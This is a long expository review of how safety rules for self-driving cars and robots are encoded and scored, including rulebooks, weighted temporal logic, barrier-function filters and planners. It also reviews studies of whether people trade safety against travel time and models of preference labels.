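Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for self-driving systems, use a score that turns a rulebook into a single number. A violated rule $r$ weighs 2 to the power of $m_r$, the number of rules with lower priority. The error value of a trajectory is the sum of these weights:

$$E = \sum_{r\ \text{violated}} 2^{m_r}$$

The example has four rules. "No collision" has three rules below it, so its weight is $2^3 = 8$. The next rule has two below it and a weight of 4. The last two, one of which is "right clearance", share the lowest rank and have a weight of 1 each. A car that hits something and also passes too close to a vehicle on its right scores 8 + 1 = 9. A car that breaks every rule except "no collision" scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is better because lower scores are preferred.

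The weights of $m$ lower rules add up to at most $2^m - 1$, so the penalty for breaking all of them is always smaller than the penalty for breaking the rule above them. A weighted sum can preserve this priority order because each rule adds its weight only once. It couldn't do so for metres of progress, which can add up without limit.

However, the error value ignores severity, so hitting a car at walking pace adds 8, the same as hitting it at 100 km/h. It can also rank rules that the experts left unranked, because a rule with five others below it weighs 32 and a rule with one below it weighs 2.

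### Scoring a rule over time

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, such as speed and position. It has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so an engineer can write a rule like "wait before the crossing until the pedestrian has left".

Each formula assigns a trajectory a *robustness* score, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows by how much. For "always stay on the road", the score is the smallest distance to the road edge at any moment. A car that comes within half a metre of the edge scores 0.5, and a car that goes 0.3 metres over it scores −0.3. "Eventually" uses the largest value over time instead of the smallest. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the higher.

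Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, fit this score to people's preferences by multiplying its parts by positive weights. For two requirements joined by "and", with robustness scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the weighted score is

$$r = \min(w_1 r_1,\ w_2 r_2)$$

Suppose the car must stay on the road and also keep a minimum gap to the car ahead. The table gives the margins for three clips and their scores under two sets of weights, with the weight for the road edge first:

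| Clip | Margin at road edge | Gap beyond the minimum | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 m | 4 m | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | −0.3 m | 10 m | −0.3 | −0.9 |

With equal weights, D beats C. Tripling the first weight reverses this, which would suit someone who cares more about a long gap than about distance from the edge. A larger weight makes a margin matter less here, because that margin is then less likely to be the lower of the two. Clip E loses to both under any positive weights, because its negative score stays negative.

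The program searches for weights that score the preferred clip higher in as many pairs as possible. Multiplying all the weights in the example by the same factor leaves every ranking unchanged, and Karagulle and colleagues prove that the program only needs to search values up to 1. No weights can reproduce a preference for a clip that breaks the rule over one that follows it, so the program fits as many of the other pairs as it can.

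### Stop signs and pedestrian crossings

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people and two simulated scenes. In one, a car had to stop before a stop sign, but could choose how to approach and where to stop. In the other, a car approached a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and could either stop or slow down enough to let her cross. For each scene, the team simulated 100 trajectories that obeyed the rule, and participants compared 50 pairs. The program learned from 35 pairs and predicted the person's choices on the other 15. The team repeated this with ten random splits per person.

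The simplest way of finding weights was to draw 1,000 random settings and keep the best. It did slightly better than a gradient-based search at the stop sign, and the gradient-based search was too slow to finish in the pedestrian scene. The table compares random sampling with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard method of classification:

| Method | Correct predictions, stop sign | Correct predictions, pedestrian |
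|---|---|---|
| Weighted formula | 77.0% | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

So restricting the program to rule-abiding scores did not reduce accuracy. To test safety, the team took one participant's answers about the stop sign and added 100 pairs in which only one car obeyed the rule. The weighted formula always ranked the car that obeyed it higher, as its construction guarantees. The Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% of pairs and the support vector machine in 31%, both worse than chance.

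One possible explanation is that the participant liked the car to stop close to the sign. A program trained only on legal stops could then learn that a smaller margin is better, and running the sign would count as an even smaller margin. After training on 50 additional pairs that each included a violation, the support vector machine made no mistakes on the remaining pairs and the Bradley–Terry model was right 87% of the time. The formula's advantage is therefore largest where engineers can't produce realistic violations for training.

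The experiment also suggests a limit on how many comparisons people can handle. Karagulle and colleagues report that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming, and they plan to reduce the number with active learning. In the stop-sign scenario, participants compared the same 50 pairs twice, and every method predicted the choices of less consistent participants less accurately.

### When people's own choices are unsafe

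Most preference learning assumes that people prefer safe behaviour and demonstrate it. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, published in November 2025, deals with users who can't judge safety reliably, or whose preferences conflict with it. It extends the weighted formula to rankings and demonstrations. The program splits a ranking into all its pairs, and for demonstrations it looks for weights that score the demonstrated trajectories highly. If someone demonstrates driving off the road, the weights can bring that trajectory's score closer to zero but never above it.

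The program also searches for weights more systematically. Taking logarithms turns products of weights into sums, which lets a standard optimiser find the weights that fit the most pairs. The search can be slow on large problems. In a test on Formula 1 race results, the researchers limited it to four hours, so the weights it found were not guaranteed to be the best.

In another test, a simulated robot had to visit one of two areas and then a third, while avoiding a forbidden square in the middle. The researchers made up answers to five comparisons, and reversing one of them changed the robot's path. They present this as sensitivity to preferences, but it also means one mistaken answer can change the path. Such a mistake does much less harm here than in a method that learns safety from the same answers, because the formula still rules out the forbidden square.

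The structure of the formula can also prevent the program from learning some preferences. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four compliant clips and two requirements joined by "and". Two of the clips have moderate margins on both requirements, and the other two have a large margin on one and a tiny margin on the other. Changing the weights produces only 7 of the 24 possible rankings. For instance, no weights rank both lopsided clips above both balanced ones. The expert can solve this by joining two copies of the formula with "or" and giving each its own weights, which keeps the rule's meaning and allows all 24 rankings.

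### Adjusting how cautious a safety filter is

Engineers can also enforce a rule while the machine is moving, with a safety filter that corrects each command before the machine carries it out. One common kind uses a control barrier function $h$, which is positive when the machine is inside its safe limits and zero at the boundary. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving those limits after starting inside them. The filter picks the command that is closest to the planned one and satisfies $\dot h \geq -\alpha h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$. Suppose $h$ is the distance to an obstacle and $\alpha$ is 2 per second. A robot 50 centimetres away may then approach at up to one metre per second, but a robot 10 centimetres away at only 20 centimetres per second. The allowed speed falls to zero with the distance, so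 in theory the robot never hits the obstacle. A higher $\alpha$ lets it slow down later.

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used preferences to choose $\alpha$ and three other settings that allow for disturbances and measurement errors. A four-legged robot tried three combinations per round, and a person compared its performance and labelled each run safe or unsafe. With settings calculated for the worst case, the robot stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal. After 30 rounds in simulation, with minor safety violations, the program found settings that took the robot between the obstacles. The preferred $\alpha$ rose from 3 in simulation to 4 after seven more rounds indoors, then to 5 after three outdoors, the highest value the team had allowed.

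In this experiment the form of the rule stayed fixed, but a person's preferences set the safety margin. The team gave up the worst-case guarantee and relied on the user's judgement. Cosner and colleagues defend this by pointing out that any positive settings keep some protection, and that an unsafe run is undesirable but not necessarily catastrophic. This approach is reasonable for a robot limited to 0.3 metres per second, but would be much harder to defend for a car.

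### Rules that cannot all be met

Drivers sometimes have to break one rule to obey another, such as crossing a line to avoid an obstacle. *ScenicRules* includes a real case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, and the car swerved and nearly entered the oncoming side of the road. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes rulebooks as a way to pick the lesser evil. Censi and colleagues do not forbid any trajectory outright, so a rulebook can still rank the options when all of them are bad.

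A weighted formula is less suited to such cases. If every option breaks the rule, all the scores are negative, and weights learned from safe clips determine which requirement the car violates. Suppose the weights are 3 for staying on the road and 1 for following distance. Going 0.3 metres over the road edge then scores −0.9 and following 0.5 metres too closely scores −0.5, so the car would follow too closely, whereas with equal weights it would leave the road. The weight of 3 came from someone who cared less about distance from the edge, yet it makes leaving the road count three times as much. Engineers can avoid this by ranking violations with a rulebook and using the learned weights only to choose among options that comply.

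A strict order can also produce results many people would reject. In one simulation by Censi and colleagues, two oncoming vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car can't stop in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down. If the rulebook gives priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, not engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability.

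Enforcing strict priorities is also slow, because the planner must solve a separate problem for each priority level in every cycle. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) instead solves a single problem with four penalty weights, for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The weights differ by orders of magnitude. Planning typically took 28 of the 100 milliseconds available per cycle.

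This brings back the trade-off that fixed rules were meant to remove. A large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh a safety violation, because even collision avoidance is enforced only through a penalty. The penalties grow with the square of the violation, so intruding one centimetre into a safety margin is penalised a ten-thousandth as much as intruding one metre. In 150 simulated scenes, the planner did about as well on average as recorded human drivers on 16 safety and traffic rules, but its compliance was 2.1 percentage points lower on staying within the drivable area and 2.3 points lower on speed limits. Hajieghrary and colleagues don't call the planner formally safe. It does keep one feature of the rulebook, a record at every step of which rules were violated and by how much.

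### Exceptions and thresholds

Traffic rules have exceptions. An ambulance may drive against traffic, and a driver with the right of way loses it at a red light. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) handles exceptions with default rules. For example, the car has the right of way at an intersection unless a higher-priority rule applies, such as the one for red lights. Someone still has to think of every exception. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

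Preferences can help show where the rules are in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues sort their 19 rules into groups and start from a default order, which agrees with about 81% of people's choices. In one scene, several pedestrians walk close to the car. The default order ranks swerving higher because it keeps more distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The program can reorder the groups in each scene to match such choices, while keeping the most safety-critical rules at the top. When a weighted formula can't reproduce someone's preference for a violation, engineers could review that pair to see whether the exception is justified.

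Thresholds are harder to leave to experts, because the law often doesn't supply a number. Rule 126 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to leave enough room to stop safely. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns this into a base stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. Suppose the base distance is 50 metres, a wet road has a factor of 2 and fog has a factor of 1.5. The formula gives 100 metres, whereas multiplying by both factors would give 150, and the engineer has to choose which formula to use.

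Small changes in wording matter too. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car rather than the whole car to be on the correct side of the road, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs of trajectories differently.

A strict order makes thresholds especially important. If clearance ranks above staying in the lane and the minimum clearance is 1.5 metres, a car passing at 1.49 metres must cross the lane boundary to gain the last centimetre. Learning the threshold from people's choices would make it less arbitrary. Censi and colleagues recommend this to adapt to local driving habits, and argue that it can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules rank higher. That holds only if the higher rules ensure safety by themselves, because clearance is also a safety margin.

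### Guarantees for the modelled world

The guarantee that a violation scores below a compliant clip applies to the positions and speeds the program receives. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the pedestrian rule doesn't apply, and the car can satisfy the formula while driving straight through the crossing. Karagulle and colleagues scored simulated trajectories with known positions and left controlling a car with the learned formula to future work. Their study shows that the method ranks clips safely, but it doesn't test whether a car using it would drive safely.

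A rulebook is similarly limited because it compares outcomes as if they were known in advance. As explained earlier, a planner that gave strict priority to minimising the *probability* of a collision would keep the car parked.

Engineers can add margins for sensor errors and unexpected movements, but too much margin can stop the machine from doing its job, as it did with Cosner's robot. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022) write in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* that valid barrier functions are hard to construct, but that engineers can usually find a conservative one that covers only part of the truly safe set. They start from such a function and train a neural network to enlarge the set, while a separate controller keeps the machine safe during training.

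Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a learned reward also fails when the cameras miss a pedestrian. If a car with a written rule has an accident, engineers can at least check separately whether the car detected the pedestrian and whether the rule required it to wait. If the rule was wrong, they can correct it without collecting new preferences. With a neural-network reward, they would first have to work out whether the reward favored waiting for pedestrians.

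## Do people put safety first or trade it against time?

People will trade minor rules against time once they can see how much time a rule adds. No experiment described here offered people a large time saving in exchange for a serious danger, so it is still unknown whether they would accept that trade. Most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions, such as which of two drives looks more reasonable or how close a robot should come.

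### Telling a trade from a priority

Suppose viewers compare two clips of a car passing a pedestrian. In the slower clip, the car leaves a gap of 1.5 metres. In the faster clip, it passes closer and saves some time. A viewer who uses a weight might give up 20 seconds for each extra metre of clearance. A viewer with a strict priority always picks the wider gap. A viewer with a threshold rejects any gap under 0.8 metres and otherwise cares only about time. They would choose as follows:

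| Gap in the faster clip | Time saved | Weight | Strict priority | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 5 s | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| 1 m | 30 s | Faster | Slower | Faster |
| 0.5 m | 5 s | Slower | Slower | Slower |
| 0.5 m | 30 s | Faster | Slower | Slower |

If the faster clips saved only five seconds, the viewer with a weight and the viewer with a strict priority would give identical answers. The viewer with a threshold would also seem to have a strict priority if every faster clip had a gap of half a metre. Researchers therefore have to vary both the danger and the time saved to find out which kind of viewer they have.

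### Which drive looks more reasonable

Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, collected the largest set of human choices about driving for *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021). They simulated 92 traffic scenarios and several ways of driving through each, 576 drives in all. Sixty-five people, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched pairs of videos and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

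The team fitted a Bradley–Terry score to every drive and counted the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the group's choice. The median annotator agreed with the group's choice 84.1% of the time. More than 90% of annotators made the same choice on 45% of the pairs, and the vote was 60 to 40 or closer on 11%.

The team also measured how badly each drive broke 14 rules, which experts had arranged by priority in a rulebook without seeing any of the choices. Avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users came first, followed by avoiding collisions with vehicles and staying on the drivable part of the road. Keeping a safe distance, obeying the speed limit and staying in lane came lower. Two drives are compared on the highest-ranked rule that either one breaks, and the drive that breaks it less badly wins.

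Helou and colleagues compared the rulebook with several models trained on the choices. One was logistic regression, which gives each rule a weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear reward, so the experiment sets a priority order against a set of weights on the same human choices. Another model, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees and can represent thresholds and combinations of rules. Chang and colleagues later tested their own fixed order, from the ScenicRules benchmark, on the same data:

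| Model | How it settles conflicts | Correct, all pairs | Correct where over nine in ten agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook from Helou and colleagues | Priority order | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression | Weights | 79.1% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook from Chang and colleagues | Priority order | 80.9% | Not reported |
| Random forest | Thresholds and combinations | 82.3% | 93.3% |

The rulebook from Helou and colleagues left 118 pairs unranked, and a small decision tree trained on the choices ranked those. The overall figures vary by about two or three points depending on how the researchers split the data, so the test doesn't clearly show whether weights or a priority order predicts the choices better. Still, experts who saw none of the choices predicted them about as well as the fitted weights did, which is impressive.

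Chang and colleagues attribute much of their remaining error to differences between people, since even the median annotator disagrees with the group on about 16% of pairs. That is a fair explanation for close votes, where every model in Helou and colleagues' detailed results did little better than guessing. But their rulebook also got about 13% (roughly 100 pairs) of the verdicts on which more than nine in ten people agreed wrong. Logistic regression got nearly 10% of these wrong too, so some of the errors probably come from the rules themselves. Helou and colleagues found, for example, that they needed rules about comfort and giving way at pedestrian crossings.

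### Where people overruled the order

Some individual pairs are more informative than the averages. In one, a car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook gives higher priority to staying on the correct side, so it ranks the close pass as better. All 14 annotators preferred the car that strayed, so people didn't follow a strict priority, at least for these two rules. They may have weighed a large breach against a small one, or ignored the small one because it fell below some threshold. Helou and colleagues suggest adding such a threshold to the rulebook and learning its value from data.

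In another pair, one car changed lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians who were off the road, while the other stayed in its lane and passed closer to them. All 14 annotators preferred the car that stayed in its lane. Helou and colleagues concluded that the rule's clearance threshold may be too strict.

The pedestrian scene described earlier was similar. Most people wanted the car to hold its course, although the default order favoured swerving. Chang and colleagues point out that the pedestrians had closed the gap, not the car. People may excuse a narrow gap that the driver didn't cause, or they may think an abrupt swerve is itself dangerous. Under either explanation, they weren't giving up safety to save time.

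Speed also affected how people judged clearance. In a pair with pedestrians on the road, 33 of 34 annotators chose the car that broke the clearance rule more badly, because the other car was going much faster. The rule already required more clearance at higher speeds, but evidently not enough. These annotators seem to have treated speed as part of the danger. A reward that counts speed only as progress would rank this pair incorrectly, even with a sensible weight on clearance.

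When the harm was severe, most people did follow the experts' order. 29 of 34 annotators preferred a drive that hit a vehicle to one that hit a pedestrian. The rulebook gave the same ranking, but logistic regression and the random forest both gave the opposite ranking. About 14% of all pairs contained a collision of some kind, so a general shortage of collisions doesn't fully explain the models' mistake. The five dissenting votes are hard to interpret, because the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

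Together, these pairs suggest that people firmly put avoiding the worst harms first but are flexible about lesser rules. Either a rulebook that tolerates small breaches or weights that rise steeply with the severity of harm would fit that pattern.

### How much depends on the wording of a rule

A gap of one or two points between models may not mean much, because a small change in one rule can move the results by about as much. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the car's centre was on the correct side of the road, the 69 verdicts mentioned earlier changed and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 78.9%. That is a net loss of about 34 correct verdicts, slightly more than the difference between their rulebook and logistic regression.

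The change also altered which rule decided the outcome in 171 pairs. Another change classed nearby vehicles as ahead, left or right according to the direction the car was facing instead of its future path. It changed only 23 verdicts, but it changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs. Two rulebooks can therefore match people's choices equally often but imply different priorities, so a high score doesn't show that the people who made the choices had the rulebook's priorities in mind.

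The order can also vary by situation. When the program kept the safety-critical group at the top and reordered the others for each scenario, agreement with human choices rose to 85.1% if it could swap only neighbouring groups, and to 86.0% if it could swap any two. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that people's priorities depend on context, and the pedestrian scene supports this. But some of the gain may be chance, because each scenario has only about 18 pairs, four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and the program appears to have tuned and scored each order on the same pairs. By comparison, adjusting the rules' thresholds and testing on separate scenarios raised accuracy only to 81.8%.

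### Time was missing from the driving test

None of the 14 rules rewards a car for arriving sooner. Helou and colleagues say that viewers find it difficult to judge speed and comfort from a simulation. They asked viewers which drive was more reasonable, without mentioning a passenger in a hurry. The ScenicRules benchmark has rules for progress and comfort, but Chang and colleagues left them out of this test because of data limitations.

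They argue that including these rules wouldn't have lowered accuracy, since those rules rank last. That is probably true, but only because the last rule in a strict order has almost no effect: it decides a pair only when the two drives tie on every rule above it, and just 4% of drives in this dataset broke no rule at all. To find out whether people trade safety against time, researchers would have to let a large enough gain in progress outweigh a breach of a safety rule and check whether the predictions improved. They would also need pairs in which one car arrives noticeably earlier.

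So the agreement of around 80% shows how people rank one kind of bad driving against another, but it is weak evidence about what they would accept to get somewhere faster. The driving study described earlier gives a better hint. One participant accepted what they saw as near misses to go faster, but that was one person out of ten.

### Rules that people wrote and then relaxed

The best evidence that people trade safety against time comes from a simulated warehouse. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to write traffic rules for a robot that carries materials around a factory floor. Participants wrote an average of 21 rules each, drawing one-way and two-way roads, reduced-speed zones, and areas for the robot to avoid.

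The program first planned routes that followed every rule as far as possible. It then showed each person up to 20 pairs of routes, usually the best one so far and an alternative. For each route, the screen showed the duration and listed the prohibitions and speed limits it broke. Participants could see exactly how much longer it took to follow the rules, so these choices test safety against time much more directly than choices between driving videos.

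Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative. They chose the alternative in 44% of comparisons and rejected the original route in 62% of the tasks they saw. Compared with having no rules, the robot's journeys took 81% longer on average under the original rules and 55% longer after the comparisons. The program had kept the weights as high as people's answers allowed, so this reduction is a cautious estimate of how much time they were willing to save.

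The weights in this study are in units of time, which makes them easy to interpret. Let $t(P)$ be the duration of route $P$, $\phi_k(P)$ the number of route segments to which rule $k$ applies, and $w_k$ its weight. The program assumes that people prefer the route with the lower cost:

$$C(P)=t(P)+\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(P)$$

Suppose a route around a forbidden area takes 90 seconds and a route through it takes 60. If the crossing counts as one segment, a person who accepts the shortcut values keeping the robot out of the area at less than 30 seconds, and a person who refuses it values that at more than 30. Roads get a negative weight, which rewards using them, so a person may also prefer a slower route that follows a road.

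People who had written more rules tended to accept more alternatives. Wilde and colleagues conclude that users hadn't realised how much their rules would slow the robot down. Almost half said they would have liked to change their rules during the comparisons. This makes it hard to fix the rules in advance, because people may write a rule as absolute and abandon it when they see the delay it causes. Trained staff might foresee the delay better. The ten participants who had used the system before relaxed their rules less and saved less time.

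The mixture of acceptances and refusals is what we would expect if people weighed safety against time, but another explanation also fits. A person might treat some rules as absolute and others as suggestions, and accept a route only if it broke no absolute rule. Some participants reported something like this. They said they rejected a route because it broke both a major rule and a minor one, but would have accepted it if it had broken only the minor one.

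At least four people each gave answers that no single set of weights in the linear model could explain. The other 27 people's answers don't provide much support for the model either. Each person gave at most 20 answers, but a typical set of rules had more than 20 weights, because every one-way road needs two and every two-way road needs four. With so many adjustable weights, the model can fit many patterns of choice, including a strict priority, which it can represent with a very large weight.

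The main limitation is that safety was hardly at stake. Wilde and colleagues told participants that the robot would avoid obstacles on its own and that the rules were for guiding its behaviour to suit their preferences. Someone who lets a robot take a shortcut through a busy area, knowing it will stop for people, has traded tidiness or predictability for time. The same person might refuse if the shortcut made an injury more likely.

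### What people say they put first

People describe something much more like a strict priority when researchers ask them directly. Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. All 12 named either safety or efficiency as the most important criterion, and most considered their criteria in order of importance. Lyu and colleagues don't report how many put safety first. Participants used "safety" to mean avoiding collisions, keeping the can away from the edge of the table and not using too much force, so they were thinking mainly about objects rather than injuries to people.

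Some of these priorities changed as people learned more about the task. One participant first thought that the robot must never knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up afterwards. After seeing the robot knock a can down and still grab it, he changed where he ranked collisions. He had apparently cared about them because they could keep the robot from completing the task. Other participants couldn't decide how much a long path should count, because they didn't know what length was normal. The priorities people state before seeing the range of outcomes may therefore be provisional.

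Lyu and colleagues then ran a larger study with 42 people, half of whom used a plain screen with two videos side by side. Afterwards, these 21 people went through a list of features and said which ones they had overlooked:

| Feature | People who overlooked it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 |
| Distance, such as from the table edge | 2 |
| Time taken | 6 |
| Path length | 6 |
| Speed | 7 |
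| Contact force | 14 |

Labels can look like a strict priority for safety even when the person who gave them never considered time. Someone who notices every collision but not how long the robot takes will always pick the clip without a collision. The videos made people more likely to overlook time, because every clip showed a successful run of eight seconds or less, so the two robots' times could differ by only a few seconds.

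People also sometimes chose differently when they saw the same pair twice. Half of the participants used a plain screen, and their second choice matched their first 79% of the time. The other half used a screen that marked key moments, such as collisions, and displayed unusual values of features like path length. Their choices matched 89% of the time. So some of the apparent noise in people's trade-offs comes from details they missed, and better displays can reduce it.

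Comments from participants in the larger study support both answers. One participant considered power consumption only when he couldn't separate the clips by his main criteria, such as collisions and smoothness, which is how a priority order works. Another wanted the system to show how severe each collision was, since some do no damage. If people care about severity, they probably don't put avoiding every collision above every gain in time, and they might accept a light touch between two cans to save a few seconds. Lyu and colleagues didn't fit a priority order or a set of weights to the labels, so we can't check whether participants chose the way they said they did.

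### How much distance people want

Studies of robots moving around people measure a preference for clearance more directly. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (De Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), 24 people encountered a small wheeled robot in a virtual room and corridor. They used a handheld controller to draw the path they wanted the robot to take past them, and squeezed a trigger to set its speed. The robot drove the path immediately, and participants could keep the path or draw another.

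On these paths, the robot's closest distance to the person averaged 1.1 metres (± 0.2) and was similar in both settings. A program then learned to drive the robot the way each person preferred. Its paths were longer and stayed further from the person than those of two standard navigation programs. Participants rated its paths as more comfortable, but they always saw them last, which may have influenced their ratings.

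People clearly wanted more room than a short path would have given them. But the robot had no urgent task, and its late arrival didn't inconvenience anyone. At the speeds available, an extra metre of travel took between four and ten seconds. Participants also said in a survey that they wanted personalised behaviour even if it might mean longer paths, but the question didn't specify how much longer, so their answers don't show how much time they would give up for more room. The similar distances in the room and the corridor could reflect a threshold of about a metre, or a trade-off in which detours happened to add about the same amount of time in both places.

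The distances measure comfort more than risk. The robot moved at no more than 0.25 metres per second, a fraction of walking pace, so it couldn't have done much harm. One participant liked it to pass in a smooth curve within view, and another wanted it to follow the wall. Neither preference is easy to express as a chance of collision.

A few people describe a threshold in their own words. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) asked 12 participants how a utensil's sharpness should affect a robot arm's distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. One wanted knives kept further away than forks, but added that "past a certain distance it doesn't matter how far they are". In two of the 12 answers about the person and two of the 12 about the stove, participants said that extra distance stops mattering at some point. Another described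 a safety zone around the person that no utensil should enter and that should be larger for sharper utensils. In most of the other answers, participants said only that sharper or hotter things should be further away.

The question didn't mention time or path length, so these answers show where people stop wanting more distance, and not what they would give up to get it. They are still useful for writing a reward. If $d$ is the distance and $d_0$ is the point beyond which more of it has no value, the clearance term can be

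$$w\cdot\min(d,\,d_0)$$

At a weight of 20 seconds per metre with no cap, passing at 4 metres instead of 1 would be worth a detour of up to 60 seconds. If extra distance stops mattering at 1.1 metres, the same change is worth only 2 seconds. This kind of threshold fits easily into a weighted reward, because it limits how much clearance is worth but still lets the robot come closer when there is a good reason to. The answer about a safety zone seems to describe a different requirement, a minimum distance that the robot must always keep.

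Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also argue that context changes how much a distance matters without changing the person's underlying preference for safety. Someone may let the arm pass directly over a cold stove but insist that it stay well away from a hot one. If the reward model receives the distance but not the temperature, these choices will look inconsistent, or as if the person's safety weight kept changing. This could also partly explain the context-dependent priorities in the driving data.

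### Passengers who want more caution than they show as drivers

People may not want a machine to copy the trade-off between safety and time that they make in their own driving, where slowing down means arriving later. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Chandrayee Basu, Anca Dragan and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. However, the participants tended to choose the style they believed was their own.

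This suggests that a reward learned from someone's driving would give safety too little weight for that person as a passenger. It also means asking people to describe their own style is a poor substitute for letting them compare drives. But the preference for caution doesn't show that people put safety strictly first. A defensive car still overtakes, merges and accepts some risk, so a passenger who chooses it may just give safety more weight. Part of the difference may also come from how much people trust the car.

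### An experiment that could separate the answers

Researchers could combine the strengths of these studies. Like Wilde and colleagues, they could show people the duration of each option and increase the time saved until the person switches or the savings become absurd. They could repeat this for breaches of different sizes, from a slightly narrow gap to a near miss, to fill in the table of gaps and savings for each person. Participants should also experience the time, for example by sitting through the journey they choose, because they lose no time when the duration is only a number on a screen.

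Even then, as with road departures, if someone refused every time saving on offer, their answers would set no upper limit on the weight they give to safety. An engineer could treat safety as a priority within the tested range, but not beyond it. For crashes, people would again have to compare different chances of crashing, and most clips of the riskier option would look safe. Their answers would then depend on whether they can see a danger that doesn't lead to an accident.

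## Do labels judge what happened or what could go wrong?

People's labels reflect what they expect to happen after a clip ends as well as what it shows. There is much less evidence on whether people recognize a risky choice when it happens to turn out well. Suppose a car overtakes on a blind bend, nothing comes the other way, and the clip ends with the car further along the road. Viewers will prefer this clip to one in which the car waits if they judge the outcome, but not if they judge the decision.

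### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers disagree about which score for a clip should go into the Bradley–Terry formula. The usual choice is the summed reward:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

In their 2022 study of preference models, Knox and colleagues propose *regret* instead. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that a perfect driver could expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the driver first takes action $a$ and then drives perfectly. The regret of a clip is

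$$\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

It is zero if every action was the best one available, and people should prefer the clip with less of it.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the perfect driver with the one the labeller has in mind. If the labeller believes that the car follows policy $\pi_b$, the score is

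$$\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t),\qquad A^{\pi_b}(s,a)=Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)-V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

$A$, the advantage, measures how much better an action is than what this driver would do on average. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count less. If the labeller believes that the car drives perfectly, the score is the negative of the regret, apart from the discounting.

To see how the scores differ, suppose overtaking gains 5 points, waiting gains nothing and a crash costs 1,000. On a blind bend, even a perfect driver crashes once in 100 overtakes, so overtaking is worth 5 − 10 = −5 on average. On a straight road with a tight gap, a perfect driver crashes once in 1,000 overtakes, and overtaking is worth 5 − 1 = 4. But the viewer thinks this particular car is clumsy and would crash once in 50 in either place, which makes overtaking worth −15. In both clips below, the overtake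 goes well:

| Faster clip | Summed reward | Regret | Belief that the car is clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes on a blind bend | Overtake | Wait | Wait |
| Overtakes into a tight gap | Overtake | Overtake | Wait |

Knox and colleagues describe two driving clips for which the summed reward seems plainly wrong. One ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no damage, so its summed reward is higher, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

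The choice of score also determines whether labels can reveal an acceptable level of risk. Knox and colleagues prove this with a safe option worth zero and a gamble that wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. Someone who judges outcomes without error ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is above 10, so these labels can't show whether to take it. Similarly, if a viewer always ranks a fast arrival above a slow one, and a slow one above a crash, we can't learn from those rankings how large a chance of crashing is worth taking to arrive sooner.

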